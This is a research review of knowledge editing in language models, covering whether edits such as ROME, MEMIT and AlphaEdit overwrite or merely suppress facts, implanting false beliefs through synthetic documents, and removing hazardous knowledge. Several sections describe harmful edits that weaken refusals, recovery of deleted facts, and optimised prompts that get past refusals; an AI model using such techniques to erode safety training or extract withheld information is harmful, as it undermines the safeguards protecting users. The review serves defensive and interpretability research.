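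Their claim that every method collapses on all four test sets is too strong, because on WikiCounterFact all nine methods gave the new answer to negated prompts only 4–8% of the time with Llama. Some of these completions may also have nothing to do with editing, since "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" is true before the edit and is quite a natural sentence. A comparison with the unedited model would help show how many the edit caused. The test also reveals more about the new fact than the old one. A model that completes "is not" with "English" has learned too crude a link between Darrieux and English, but it may or may not still store "French".

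Their other test bears more directly on the old fact. They asked edited models whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. The statements match the edits, so an edited model should call them true, and guessing would score 50%. Qwen2.5-7B, edited with AlphaEdit, gave the new answer to 86.0% of the usual CounterFact prompts but got only 31.2% of the true-or-false questions right. With MEMIT, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. The old facts may still have influenced its answers, or Qwen may have tended to answer "false". Asking whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is French" is true would help separate these possibilities. Either way, the edits changed how the model completes sentences much more than how it judges them, which suggests that the edits were narrow.

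### Consequences several steps away

Changing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. Cohen and colleagues studied these "ripple effects" in 2023. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) cites that study among several on how edits fail to carry over to related knowledge.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more distant consequences. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Another was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. None of these prompts stated the false fact, but a model that believed it should answer them differently.

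Researchers compared AlphaEdit with *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which a language model writes articles, textbooks and other documents as if a false fact were true. They fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The fine-tuned models mostly applied the false fact in indirect tasks and defended it in a debate, except when it was wildly implausible. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a false fact without its other consequences, and the new answers did not hold up well when challenged.

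The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it links one subject to one answer, while Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant a description several paragraphs long. They split the description into single-sentence claims and rewrote each as an edit. Failing to implant a coherent story is different from failing to replace one simple fact, but the result does show that a collection of successful edits need not change a belief. We would also expect narrow edits to generalise only partially, as these did.

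Even the deeper method did not clearly remove the old facts. Qwen3-32B was trained on synthetic documents about the false baking temperature. In one response, it acknowledged while reasoning that 350°F was common advice, then chose 450°F. A model that had only seen recipes using 450°F would have no reason to mention that advice. A model trained to believe in inverse-cube gravity used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The training had changed which fact a model normally used, but the old one still affected some answers.

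The training also changed how the model represents these facts internally, which is a deeper change than a new completion. Slocum and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. After the model was trained on synthetic documents, the classifier usually labelled the implanted fact true and the original fact false, except for the most implausible facts. This is not evidence that the original fact was erased, because a model can store a claim and represent it as false.

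### Contexts that bring back the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit *superficial* if the model gives the new answer to a prompt alone but returns to the old answer when certain text comes before it. For example, after they edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to name a different US president, the model completed "The President of the United States is" with the new name. When they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same prompt, it went back to "Joe Biden".

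They tried three kinds of opening text: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. The table shows how often LLaMA3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer on CounterFact prompts. All three methods scored 100% on the plain prompts.

| Method | After a Wikipedia summary | After repetition | After a question |
|---|---|---|---|
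| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These percentages do not show how often edits are superficial in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set by editing models with ROME, MEMIT and a third method and keeping only the cases where the old answer returned. They did not use AlphaEdit to select cases, so its results at least show that it often fails on cases where other methods have failed.

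A more serious problem is that all three kinds of opening text name the old answer. A model that had never learned Darrieux's mother tongue might also answer "French" after reading the word several times. To test for this, researchers could give the same text to a reference model, or replace "French" with a third language and check whether the edited model repeats that language instead.

### What the late attention heads contribute

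To find out how the old answer returns, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model on each prompt with and without the opening text, then copied residual-stream vectors from the run with the text into the run without it. Copying vectors at the end of the subject's name lowered the probability of the new answer, mainly in the early layers. Copying them at the last position of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one, mainly in the later layers.

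They also used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final scoring step to a vector from an earlier layer to see which words score highest. With the opening text present, the new answer built up more slowly at the subject, especially around layers 5 to 15, but it still ranked above the old answer throughout the early layers. This fits a narrow edit, because the opening text can change the key at the subject and so weaken the edited layer's correction. It gives less support to an incomplete overwrite, under which the old answer should re-emerge at that position. But the logit lens can miss information that is not yet in a form the final scoring step can use.

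At the last position, MLP layers lowered the old answer's probability, while some late attention layers raised it. The researchers switched off the attention heads whose output gave the old answer a probability above 0.1 under the logit lens. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. Across three models, each edited separately with ROME and MEMIT, the old answer's probability fell by 15.7 to 25.1 percentage points but stayed above the new answer's in all six cases. These heads therefore help bring the old answer back, but they are not the only cause.

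The researchers then looked inside the heads. Each head adds information to the residual stream through an output matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into separate directions. The head's output is then

λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + …

The weights fix the directions u₁, u₂, …, while the coefficients λ₁, λ₂, … depend on the input. For each head, Xie and colleagues selected the 5% of directions whose removal most reduced the old answer's probability under the logit lens. In three of the late heads in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME, these directions alone put the old answer among the top five words about 63% of the time, while the new answer appeared there less than 5% of the time. This gap is partly due to selecting directions that favoured the old answer. Removing the directions from the model is a better test, and it lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 52.8%. Removing the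 top 10% lowered it to 48.6%.

They conclude that the directions encode the original knowledge. If so, the heads contain a second copy of that knowledge. This is plausible because Geva, Bastings and colleagues found heads in older models whose weights linked subjects to their attributes. But a head that copied "French" from the opening text would also need a direction that makes "French" more probable. The coefficient would then be large because the word was in the prompt, not because the head's weights linked it to Darrieux. The ablations show that these heads carry the old answer to the last position, but not whether they retrieved it from the weights.

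Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern after unlearning. They trained a small Llama model to unlearn 50 topics, then used automatically optimised text to make it answer some of the questions it had started to refuse. Removing the top 10% of directions from the relevant heads lowered the old answer's probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. But the researchers optimised the text to produce the old answer, so the text itself may have steered the model towards it.

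### Recovering answers that an edit removed

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used editing to delete facts and then tried to recover them. They counted a fact as recovered if the true answer appeared in a short list of candidates. With lists of 20, they recovered up to 38% of the deleted facts when they could inspect the model's internal activations, and 29% when they could only prompt it.

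The two results favour different explanations. The activations still held traces of the deleted answer, which suggests that the model stored a second copy or that the edit did not fully overwrite the first. Prompting worked because the edit did not cover some rewordings, which suggests that it was narrow. Both figures include some lucky guesses, and comparing them with the recovery rate from a reference model would show how many. Patil and colleagues reduced the 38% to 2.4% by also deleting the internal traces, but this defence worked less well against attacks it was not designed to stop.

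Holmov and colleagues tried to reverse edits by switching off some of the edited weights. They multiplied each weight in the edited matrix by 1 or 0, using a pattern called a mask:

masked weights = edited weights ⊙ mask

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each weight by the number in the same position in the mask. They trained one mask on thousands of edits at once to make the old answers more probable than the new ones, switch off few weights, and keep the model's predictions close to the original model's. They trained separate masks for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The masks switched off 4.5–15.3% of the weights in an edited layer. For 68–82% of the edits not used in training, the mask made the old answer more probable than the new one.

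The masks could not have learned answers about subjects they had never seen, so where they brought back a specific old fact, it must have come from the model's weights. The prompt stayed the same, so a narrow edit can't explain the recovery. But the test compares only the old and edited answers, so damaging the edit could be enough to put the old one ahead. The masks also restored the original model's top prediction in 60–78% of unseen cases, but that prediction was not always the fact. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the old facts an average probability of only 4.5%.

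Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. In their account, the edited layer adds an unusually strong signal, later attention layers respond too strongly to it, and the old fact has little effect on the answer. The mask removed most of the extra attention contribution, while the later MLP layers behaved much as before. This supports their account of why the model gives the new answer, but it does not show where the old fact is stored.

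A small example shows why. Suppose that the key for Paris is (1, 1, 1), and that the matrix to be edited converts it into scores for France and Italy. Each column of the matrix starts as (1, 0), so the total is (3, 0) and the model answers "France". An edit changes only the third column, to (−2, 3). The total is now

(1, 0) + (1, 0) + (−2, 3) = (0, 3)

The model answers "Italy", and the layer's output no longer favours France at all. But if a mask switches off the third column, the total becomes (2, 0) and the model answers "France" again. Two thirds of the old score was still in the edited matrix, and the third column had been cancelling it. ROME can produce changes like this because C⁻¹ concentrates the edit in directions that other keys rarely use.

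In this example, the recovered fact comes from an incomplete overwrite. A second copy in another layer would also return once the mask weakened the new signal. The mask experiment therefore supports both explanations over a narrow edit but can't distinguish between them.

The researchers also kept the mask on while ROME made new edits, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this as evidence that edits need the masked weights. However, ROME's formula assumes the whole matrix is working, so a method designed for the remaining weights might still succeed. They did not test AlphaEdit, which restricts changes differently.

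### Facts that a model has stopped stating

Later training can also hide facts without removing all trace of them. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They fine-tuned weights throughout the attention and MLP layers rather than making localised edits. After learning the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts if each had been taught by repeating the same statement, but 46% if each had been taught with 24 varied examples.

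To check whether anything remained of the forgotten facts, they measured the log-probability of a statement of each fact before teaching it, immediately afterwards, and after all the later training:

share retained = (log P_final − log P_before) / (log P_taught − log P_before)

In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned through repetition. Teaching had raised the log-probability of each fact's statement, and the model retained a median of 69% of that gain. For example, if the log-probability had risen from −40 to −10, retaining 69% of the gain would leave it at −19.3. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from facts taught later, so newer facts seem to have displaced the older ones.

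This suggests that the overwrite was incomplete, although the later training concerned other facts and was not meant to replace the earlier ones. A higher probability for a given statement also doesn't mean that someone who doesn't already know the fact could recover it, and O'Neill and colleagues say they have not shown this. The original model is a useful reference because it never learned the forgotten fact, but it never learned the other 19 invented facts either. Training on so many strange statements might make any similar statement more probable. Comparison with a copy of the model taught only the other 19 facts would show how much of the remaining signal comes from the forgotten fact.

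## Can facts be edited in a model that has already been safety trained?

MEMIT and AlphaEdit can each change a thousand ordinary facts in a safety-trained chat model, which then ranks nearly all the new answers above the true ones. It is much less clear whether these methods can edit facts the model has learned to withhold, because a refusal doesn't show whether the edit worked.

### Success rates on chat models

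*SAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) edited 1,000 CounterFact facts in each of three safety-trained models. The scores below use the lenient CounterFact standard, which only compares the new answer with the old one.

| Model | Method | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 99.5% | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 94.9% | 65.2% |
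| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MEMIT | 99.4% | 95.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 99.9% | 97.6% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | MEMIT | 100.0% | 95.3% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 100.0% | 96.5% | 83.7% |

The test on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, is stricter because an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's top choice. MEMIT and AlphaEdit still scored 95–98% on the two smaller models.

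ROME works on chat models too, at least for one edit at a time. Xie and colleagues found that every ROME edit to Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked on the plain prompts, and the paraphrase scores were 95–99%, although their selection of cases probably inflated both results. ROME works less well for repeated edits. When Wang and colleagues used it to make 100 edits to the same Llama model, the model collapsed.

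### The missing before-and-after experiment

These scores don't show whether safety training makes facts harder to edit. To find out, researchers would need to save a model immediately before and after safety training, edit the same facts in both versions, and compare the results. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, but one would be easy to miss because papers often include a base model and its chat version for other reasons. For example, *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (2024) used both versions of Llama-2-7B, with ROME and MEMIT among its baselines.

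In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same editing methods to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, then tested general abilities such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. These abilities declined more slowly in the instruction-tuned versions as edits accumulated, most clearly with MEMIT. But the tests don't measure whether the edits worked, so the slower decline could be due to weaker edits. The instruction-tuned versions had also received safety training, so the comparison can't separate its effects from those of instruction tuning.

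Comparing scores from different papers doesn't reliably show how safety training affects editing either. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, Fang and colleagues measured a rewrite score of about 65% for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But their scores for AlphaEdit were almost identical, at 98.9% and 99.0%, so the difference for MEMIT probably comes from how each team ran it, not from safety training.

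The high scores on chat models show that safety training doesn't prevent editing, but they don't show whether it makes editing slightly easier or harder. Du and colleagues' maps of factual recall barely changed during post-training, but they don't answer this question either, because such maps are poor predictors of where edits work.

### When a refusal hides the edit

Suppose that a company trains its model not to reveal the codename of a new product, "Heron", and an editor tries to change the codename to "Falcon". These invented figures show how the model might respond when someone asks for it:

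| | Refusal | "Heron" | "Falcon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 99% | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| After the edit | 98.9% | 0.01% | 0.6% |

Before the edit, the model favoured "Heron" over "Falcon" by 500 to 1. Afterwards it favours "Falcon" by 60 to 1, but it nearly always refuses, so anyone reading its replies would conclude that the edit had failed. The edit would count as a success under Meng and colleagues' rewrite score, but would score only 0.006 on Hase and colleagues' version. The first, more lenient score is misleading for facts that a model states freely, but it is more informative here.

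However, the ratio could change because the edit made "Falcon" more probable for every product, so researchers should also check the codenames of other products. They could use the logit lens to see which codename has the higher probability in the model's intermediate layers before the model refuses, but neither test would show that the edit had removed "Heron" from the model.

Standard editing methods also make it hard to change the codename without affecting the refusal. They maximise the probability of the new answer, and when a model refuses 99% of the time, most of that probability has to come from the refusal. If the edited model then answered "Falcon", the edit might have changed the stored codename, or it might only have attached a new reply to the question.

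### Which edits weaken refusals

Wang and colleagues studied how editing affects refusals, not withheld facts. They collected 500 harmful questions and paired each with a compliant reply that the edit should produce, such as "Yes" for "Are you a racist?" They mixed these harmful edits with edits to ordinary facts, made 1,000 edits in total, and used a classifier to measure how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful questions. The table shows the results when the ordinary facts came from CounterFact.

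| Model and method | No edits | Ordinary edits only | 5% harmful | 20% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 12.3% | 12.4% | 25.9% | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 12.3% | 14.0% | 45.0% | 54.1% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, SAME | 12.3% | 12.0% | 21.1% | 31.7% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MEMIT | 9.7% | 8.7% | 10.9% | 21.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, AlphaEdit | 9.7% | 9.6% | 23.6% | 53.6% | 31.0% |
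| Qwen3-4B, SAME | 9.7% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 16.7% |

SAME (Safety-Aware Model Editing) is their own method. Harmful edits made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit substantially weakened refusals, but rewrite scores stayed above 96% throughout, so anyone checking only those scores would have missed the damage.

Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's general knowledge had deteriorated after more harmful edits with AlphaEdit, and that the model tended to give vague replies, which the classifier counted as safe. The drop from 53.6% to 31.0% therefore doesn't mean that the edits made the model safer.

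A thousand ordinary edits had little effect on refusals, but larger numbers had more, at least with AlphaEdit. With that method, the rate of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 12.3% after 500 edits to 21.0% after 2,000, then fell to 17.9% after 2,500. With MEMIT, the rate reached only 14.9%. The rise with AlphaEdit may be part of a wider deterioration, because its paraphrase score also fell during the same run, from 93.2% to 87.3%.

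Li and colleagues conclude that even dozens of edits can compromise safety. Their evidence is less direct because their two benchmarks test whether a model avoids common misconceptions and recognises toxic text, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Some scores also improved after 100 edits, and they suspect this happened because the edits had disrupted the model.

### How SAME protects refusals

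Wang and colleagues' remedy assumes that an edit weakens refusals when it moves a model's activations away from those that lead to a refusal. To find the opposite direction, they gave the model the same harmful questions with two different instructions, one that led it to comply and one that led it to refuse. They recorded the residual stream at the last edited layer and fitted a linear map from the first set of activations to the second:

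T(x) = Ax + b

For an activation h, the *safety direction* is

d = (T(h) − h) / ‖T(h) − h‖

This is a vector of length 1 that points from h towards the activation the map associates with refusal.

SAME uses this direction twice. Like MEMIT and AlphaEdit, it first searches for a change δ to the residual stream that produces the new answer, but it also rewards changes that point along d:

maximise log P(new answer) + α(δ · d)

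When it then calculates the new weights, it adds a small multiple of d to the output that the last edited layer should produce. The numbers α and β set the strength of these two adjustments. If R is the gap between the desired and current outputs, SAME replaces R with

R + (β/2)d

It also extends AlphaEdit's projection to protect the keys from harmful questions that the model answers safely, as well as keys from Wikipedia text.

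SAME reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. When 20% of the edits were harmful, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.7% of the time after editing with SAME and 54.1% after editing with AlphaEdit. Removing both uses of the safety direction from SAME raised the rate to 42.0%, so the wider protection probably accounts for much of the improvement. In Qwen3-4B, removing the direction raised the rate only from 10.6% to 13.3%. SAME also generalised slightly less well than AlphaEdit on Llama, with a paraphrase score of 89.8% against 93.6%.

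These results don't establish how ordinary editing weakens refusals, because pushing activations towards refusal should reduce unsafe answers whatever caused them. A fairer test would include an equally strong push in an unrelated direction and measure whether edits that move activations further against d weaken refusals more.

SAME doesn't show how to edit a withheld fact either. Answering "Yes" to "Are you a racist?" doesn't reveal information that the model had stored and refused to give. It is also unclear how many of the harmful edits worked. When half the edits were harmful, SAME had a rewrite score of 99.8% on Qwen3-4B, but the model gave unsafe answers only 16.7% of the time. The rewrite score may cover only the CounterFact edits.

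### Editing first and fine-tuning afterwards

Edits are less reliable when the model is trained further afterwards. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, dataset, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then fine-tuned them on reasoning or question-answering tasks. The fine-tuning either updated all the weights or used LoRA or DoRA, which train small added matrices and leave the original weights fixed. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from ZsRE before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning.

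| Model | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 93.1% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 93.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% |

Most combinations lost edits, but some lost far more than others. Full fine-tuning removed most of the edits from Llama-2-7B but left those in GPT-J almost unchanged.

The paper's most prominent figure is that fine-tuning reversed 25.27% of successful AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J on ZsRE. It applies to 10,000 edits followed by LoRA, and comes from

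edit flip ratio = edits that worked before but not after ÷ edits that worked before

The flip ratio of 25.27% is hard to reconcile with the success rate for the same experiment, which fell from 89.8% to 50.0%. If each edit had either worked or failed, losing 25.27% of the successes would have left a success rate of at least 67%. The success rate may include partial credit for answers several tokens long, but that wouldn't easily explain the result for DoRA, where the success rate fell by 66 points and the flip ratio was zero. Cheng and colleagues provide good evidence that fine-tuning can undo many edits, but the exact share is uncertain.

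AlphaEdit usually lost more than MEMIT. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite AlphaEdit's changes because these lie in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. This explanation is incomplete because, in plain gradient descent, a training example changes a matrix only along the key it produces, so directions that no training example uses should stay unchanged. But LoRA and common optimisers don't follow this rule exactly, and fine-tuning can also change the keys that reach the edited matrix.

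### Fine-tuning some layers and not others

Cheng and colleagues tested whether edits confined to a few layers survive when later training leaves those layers out. They used Llama-2-7B after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact. The edits had a success rate of 100% before fine-tuning. The rate fell to 90.6% when they trained all the layers, 60.3% when they trained only the unedited layers, and 57.8% when they trained only the edited layers. They conclude that fine-tuning either part alone removes more edits than fine-tuning the whole model.

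The figure of 90.55% for training all the layers is doubtful. In the paper's main results, that figure belongs to GPT-2 XL, while the same model, method and number of edits gave success rates of 48.6–56.9% after fine-tuning. If the main results are right, training all the layers removed at least as many edits as training some of them. The finding that edits often fail even when later training leaves their layers untouched doesn't depend on this comparison.

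Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that edits survived more often when fine-tuning left the edited layer unchanged. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL one fact at a time, then trained groups of five neighbouring layers. Edits survived least often when the group was centred on the edited layer. When they trained only layers after the 40th of 48, edited facts survived as well as facts from pretraining.

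The studies differ in model, editing method and number of edits, any of which could explain the disagreement. A single ROME edit may survive small changes to its input better than one of 1,000 edits that share the same matrices. In both studies, training the edited layers themselves removed many edits.

Wen and Zhang also compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned the edited models in four ways. Fine-tuning on instruction-following examples was the closest of these tests to editing a model before post-training. After each kind of fine-tuning, the model kept about 80% of the pretrained facts but generally a smaller share of the edited ones, even though after editing with ROME it had given the new answers an average probability above 99%, far higher than it gave the pretrained facts.

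Wen and Zhang suggest that edited facts may be more fragile because ROME puts them in one layer, while pretraining spreads facts over many. But the edited facts were false and conflicted with related facts the model still stored, which could also explain their fragility. Editing in true facts that the model didn't know would help separate these explanations.

When an edit failed, the old answer often did not return. Wen and Zhang changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, then fine-tuned the model on web text from which they had removed related passages. The probability of "Apple" fell from 99.2% to below 8%, and "Intel" rather than "Microsoft" became the top answer. They take such results to suggest that ROME erases the old fact well. But this shows only that fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the old answer back. Other prompts or interventions might, as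 they did for other edited models.

### Linked facts that come apart

An edit can also be incomplete even without later training. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained small transformers (31 million parameters) on invented facts, so the exact contents of the training data were known. In one dataset, every subject had two attributes that were either both 0 or both 1.

ROME changed the first attribute every time, but the second changed with it in only 90% of cases, so the model had not stored the pair as a single fact. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights to make the model give the same first attribute for every subject. The model still gave the original second attribute almost every time, so anyone who knew the rule linking the two attributes could work out the original first one.

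A third dataset, closer to ordinary knowledge, contained facts such as where a person works, where that employer is located, and where the person lives, which follows from the other two. Editing the employer almost never changed the home town the model gave. But the training data had stated every home town directly, and the researchers found signs that the model had not fully learned the rule linking the three facts. The failure may therefore be due more to how this model learned the facts than to editing. The experiments show that a successful edit can leave linked information unchanged, but they don't show how common this is in chat models, because none of the models tested had safety training.

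### What the order of training reveals about storage

Edits work almost perfectly on safety-trained models but often fail when the model is fine-tuned afterwards. This doesn't show that fine-tuning and editing change the same stored facts, because the order matters for simpler reasons.

If editing added a fixed change A to the weights W, and fine-tuning added a fixed change B, the order would make no difference:

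W + A + B = W + B + A

Researchers calculate each edit from the model as it is at the time. To pass testing, an edit made after safety training only has to work immediately, while an edit made before it has to survive training that doesn't reward the model for keeping it.

Later training can even disable an edit without changing the edited weights. In the earlier 2×2 example, the matrix that ROME edited returns the new value, (0, 2), for the key (1, 1), but (0.5, 0.5) for the key (1, 0). If fine-tuning changes only an earlier layer, and the edited subject now produces the key (1, 0), the same matrix no longer returns the new value for that subject.

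An edit's survival also does not show that the edit and later training use separate weights. Full fine-tuning of GPT-J trained all the weights, including the edited matrices, yet nearly all of the 1,000 AlphaEdit edits survived. An edit can withstand some interference if it makes the new answer much more probable than any other.

The order effect shows that editing and fine-tuning interact somewhere in the computation between question and answer. To find out where, researchers could save the edited matrix's keys before fine-tuning and feed them into the same matrix afterwards. If the matrix still returned the new values, fine-tuning would have left the edited association intact but changed the model's access to it.

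## Can localised edits remove hazardous knowledge that safety training leaves behind?

Localised methods can make hazardous knowledge harder to extract from a model, and one recent method deletes some of the weights that hold it. There is no good evidence yet that the remaining weights are as little help to someone seeking that knowledge as the weights of a model that never learned it.

### Why there is no single key

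ROME needs a subject, a relation and a new answer to edit a fact, such as Paris, "is located in" and Italy. Hazardous knowledge rarely comes in that form. Someone could ask about a whole dangerous procedure, one of its steps, or why an attempt failed, and none of these questions has to contain a particular name. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject, so an edit made for one question may not affect the others. There is also no obvious new answer to replace the old one.

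Many of the steps may be ordinary science. If eight of the ten steps are in textbooks, removing all ten would damage the model's knowledge of the subject. If an edit removed only the two rare steps, the model might work them out from the other eight, as a reference model trained on the textbooks might.

This overlap shows up in practice. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed hazardous biology from three models and found that the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decline.

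### What a WMDP score can show

The usual measure of hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, then

share of answers known = (score − 25%) / 75%

A score of 40% would mean that it knows 20% of the answers.

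A reference model that never saw the hazardous material would probably score above the 25% expected from guessing, because a model with a good grasp of legitimate biology can rule out some of the wrong options. A model can also score 25% because it no longer works. When Jin and colleagues ran training in reverse on the hazardous text, Qwen3.5 scored 25.0% on WMDP's biology questions, but it also fell to 28.1% on MMLU and solved none of the school maths problems in another test.

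WMDP measures whether a model can still pick out the right answers to its questions. It doesn't measure whether the model could guide someone through a procedure, and a low score doesn't show whether the knowledge was erased or only suppressed. A score that stays low after further training is better evidence of erasure, provided the model still performs well on other subjects.

### Editing where the model looks a fact up

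In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters which stage of recall an edit targets. When a model recalls a basketball player's sport, early MLP layers add "basketball" to the vector at the player's name, and later components extract it, as in the Paris and France example. The researchers call the early stage *fact lookup*. They expected methods such as causal tracing, which score a component only by its effect on the final answer, to favour later components, so that edits would leave the looked-up fact in place.

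They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, with two sets of harmless facts: the sports of 1,567 athletes, and CounterFact. To find the lookup layers for the athletes, they trained classifiers to read the sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they chose the MLP layers in those ranges. CounterFact has too many different answers for this approach, so they first found the components that directly affected the final scores, then the MLP layers that affected the answer through those components.

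The researchers then fine-tuned only the chosen components, while also training the models to keep other facts and their ability to predict ordinary text. In one experiment, they tried to make the models unlearn which sport every basketball player plays. The table shows how often the models still answered "basketball".

| Components trained | Usual prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
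| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Chosen by a faster approximation of tracing | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Training the components chosen by tracing mostly changed the answer in one format. Training the lookup layers also changed the answer in the other format, but so did training the whole model. The multiple-choice questions had four options, so a model that knew nothing about these players would pick basketball about a quarter of the time. A rate of 11.0% suggests the model had learned to avoid the word, which is different from not knowing the answer.

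The researchers edited models to assign a false sport to 16 or 64 athletes, then fine-tuned the edited models on the true sports of half of those athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the true answers when the original edit had targeted components chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% when it had targeted the lookup layers. Random guessing among the three sports would be right a third of the time. If the 20% is plain accuracy, the model still tended to give the false sports, which could hide some remaining knowledge of the true ones.

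Training the whole model, all the MLP layers or randomly chosen components kept answers from returning almost as well as training the lookup layers did. The result is therefore stronger evidence against training the components that tracing chose than for training the lookup layers. The same test on CounterFact couldn't distinguish the methods, because at most 7% of the answers returned with any method.

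For more direct evidence, the researchers trained classifiers to identify a sport from the model's activations, using athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits to components chosen by tracing, the classifiers still identified the true sport from early layers with nearly 100% accuracy. An edit to late layers can't change the activations in earlier ones, so these models still retrieved the true sport and suppressed it afterwards.

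After edits to the lookup layers, the classifiers mostly detected the false sport instead. This is what we would expect if the edits had overwritten the fact, but the researchers had also used this kind of classifier to choose which layers to edit for the athletes. A fact stored in another form, or somewhere the classifier doesn't detect it, could have survived.

### Safer responses with the knowledge still there

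Other researchers have used editing to make models refuse harmful requests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, point out that ROME and MEMIT can't be applied directly, because prompts designed to get past a model's refusals often have no clear subject. Their method, DINM, needs one such prompt with a safe and an unsafe response. It runs both responses through the model and chooses the layer l where the activations h differ most:

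toxic layer = the l with the largest ‖h_l(safe) − h_l(unsafe)‖

It then fine-tunes that layer's matrix of value vectors to make the safe response more probable while changing the answer to an ordinary request as little as possible.

Editing with one example raised the average rate of safe responses to other harmful questions and attack prompts from 43.5% to 86.7% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% in Mistral-7B. When the edited prompts are included, Mistral-7B's average was 96.6% after the researchers edited the selected layer, but 67.9% when they edited a random layer instead.

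But safe and unsafe responses differ mostly in whether they refuse or comply, so comparing them can identify a layer that distinguishes the two without locating any hazardous fact. The training also rewards refusing, as ordinary safety training does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that DINM partly erases the "toxic regions" it edits, but their classifier rated the edited weights only 2.72% less toxic. They describe their account of the mechanism as hypothetical.

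Some of the safer responses weren't refusals either. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied DINM to six models and tested each on 50 attacks. With strong edits, unsafe responses almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced little except repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car." A safety classifier counts this as safe. Weaker edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe responses. Only Qwen2-7B became safer without noticeable repetition.

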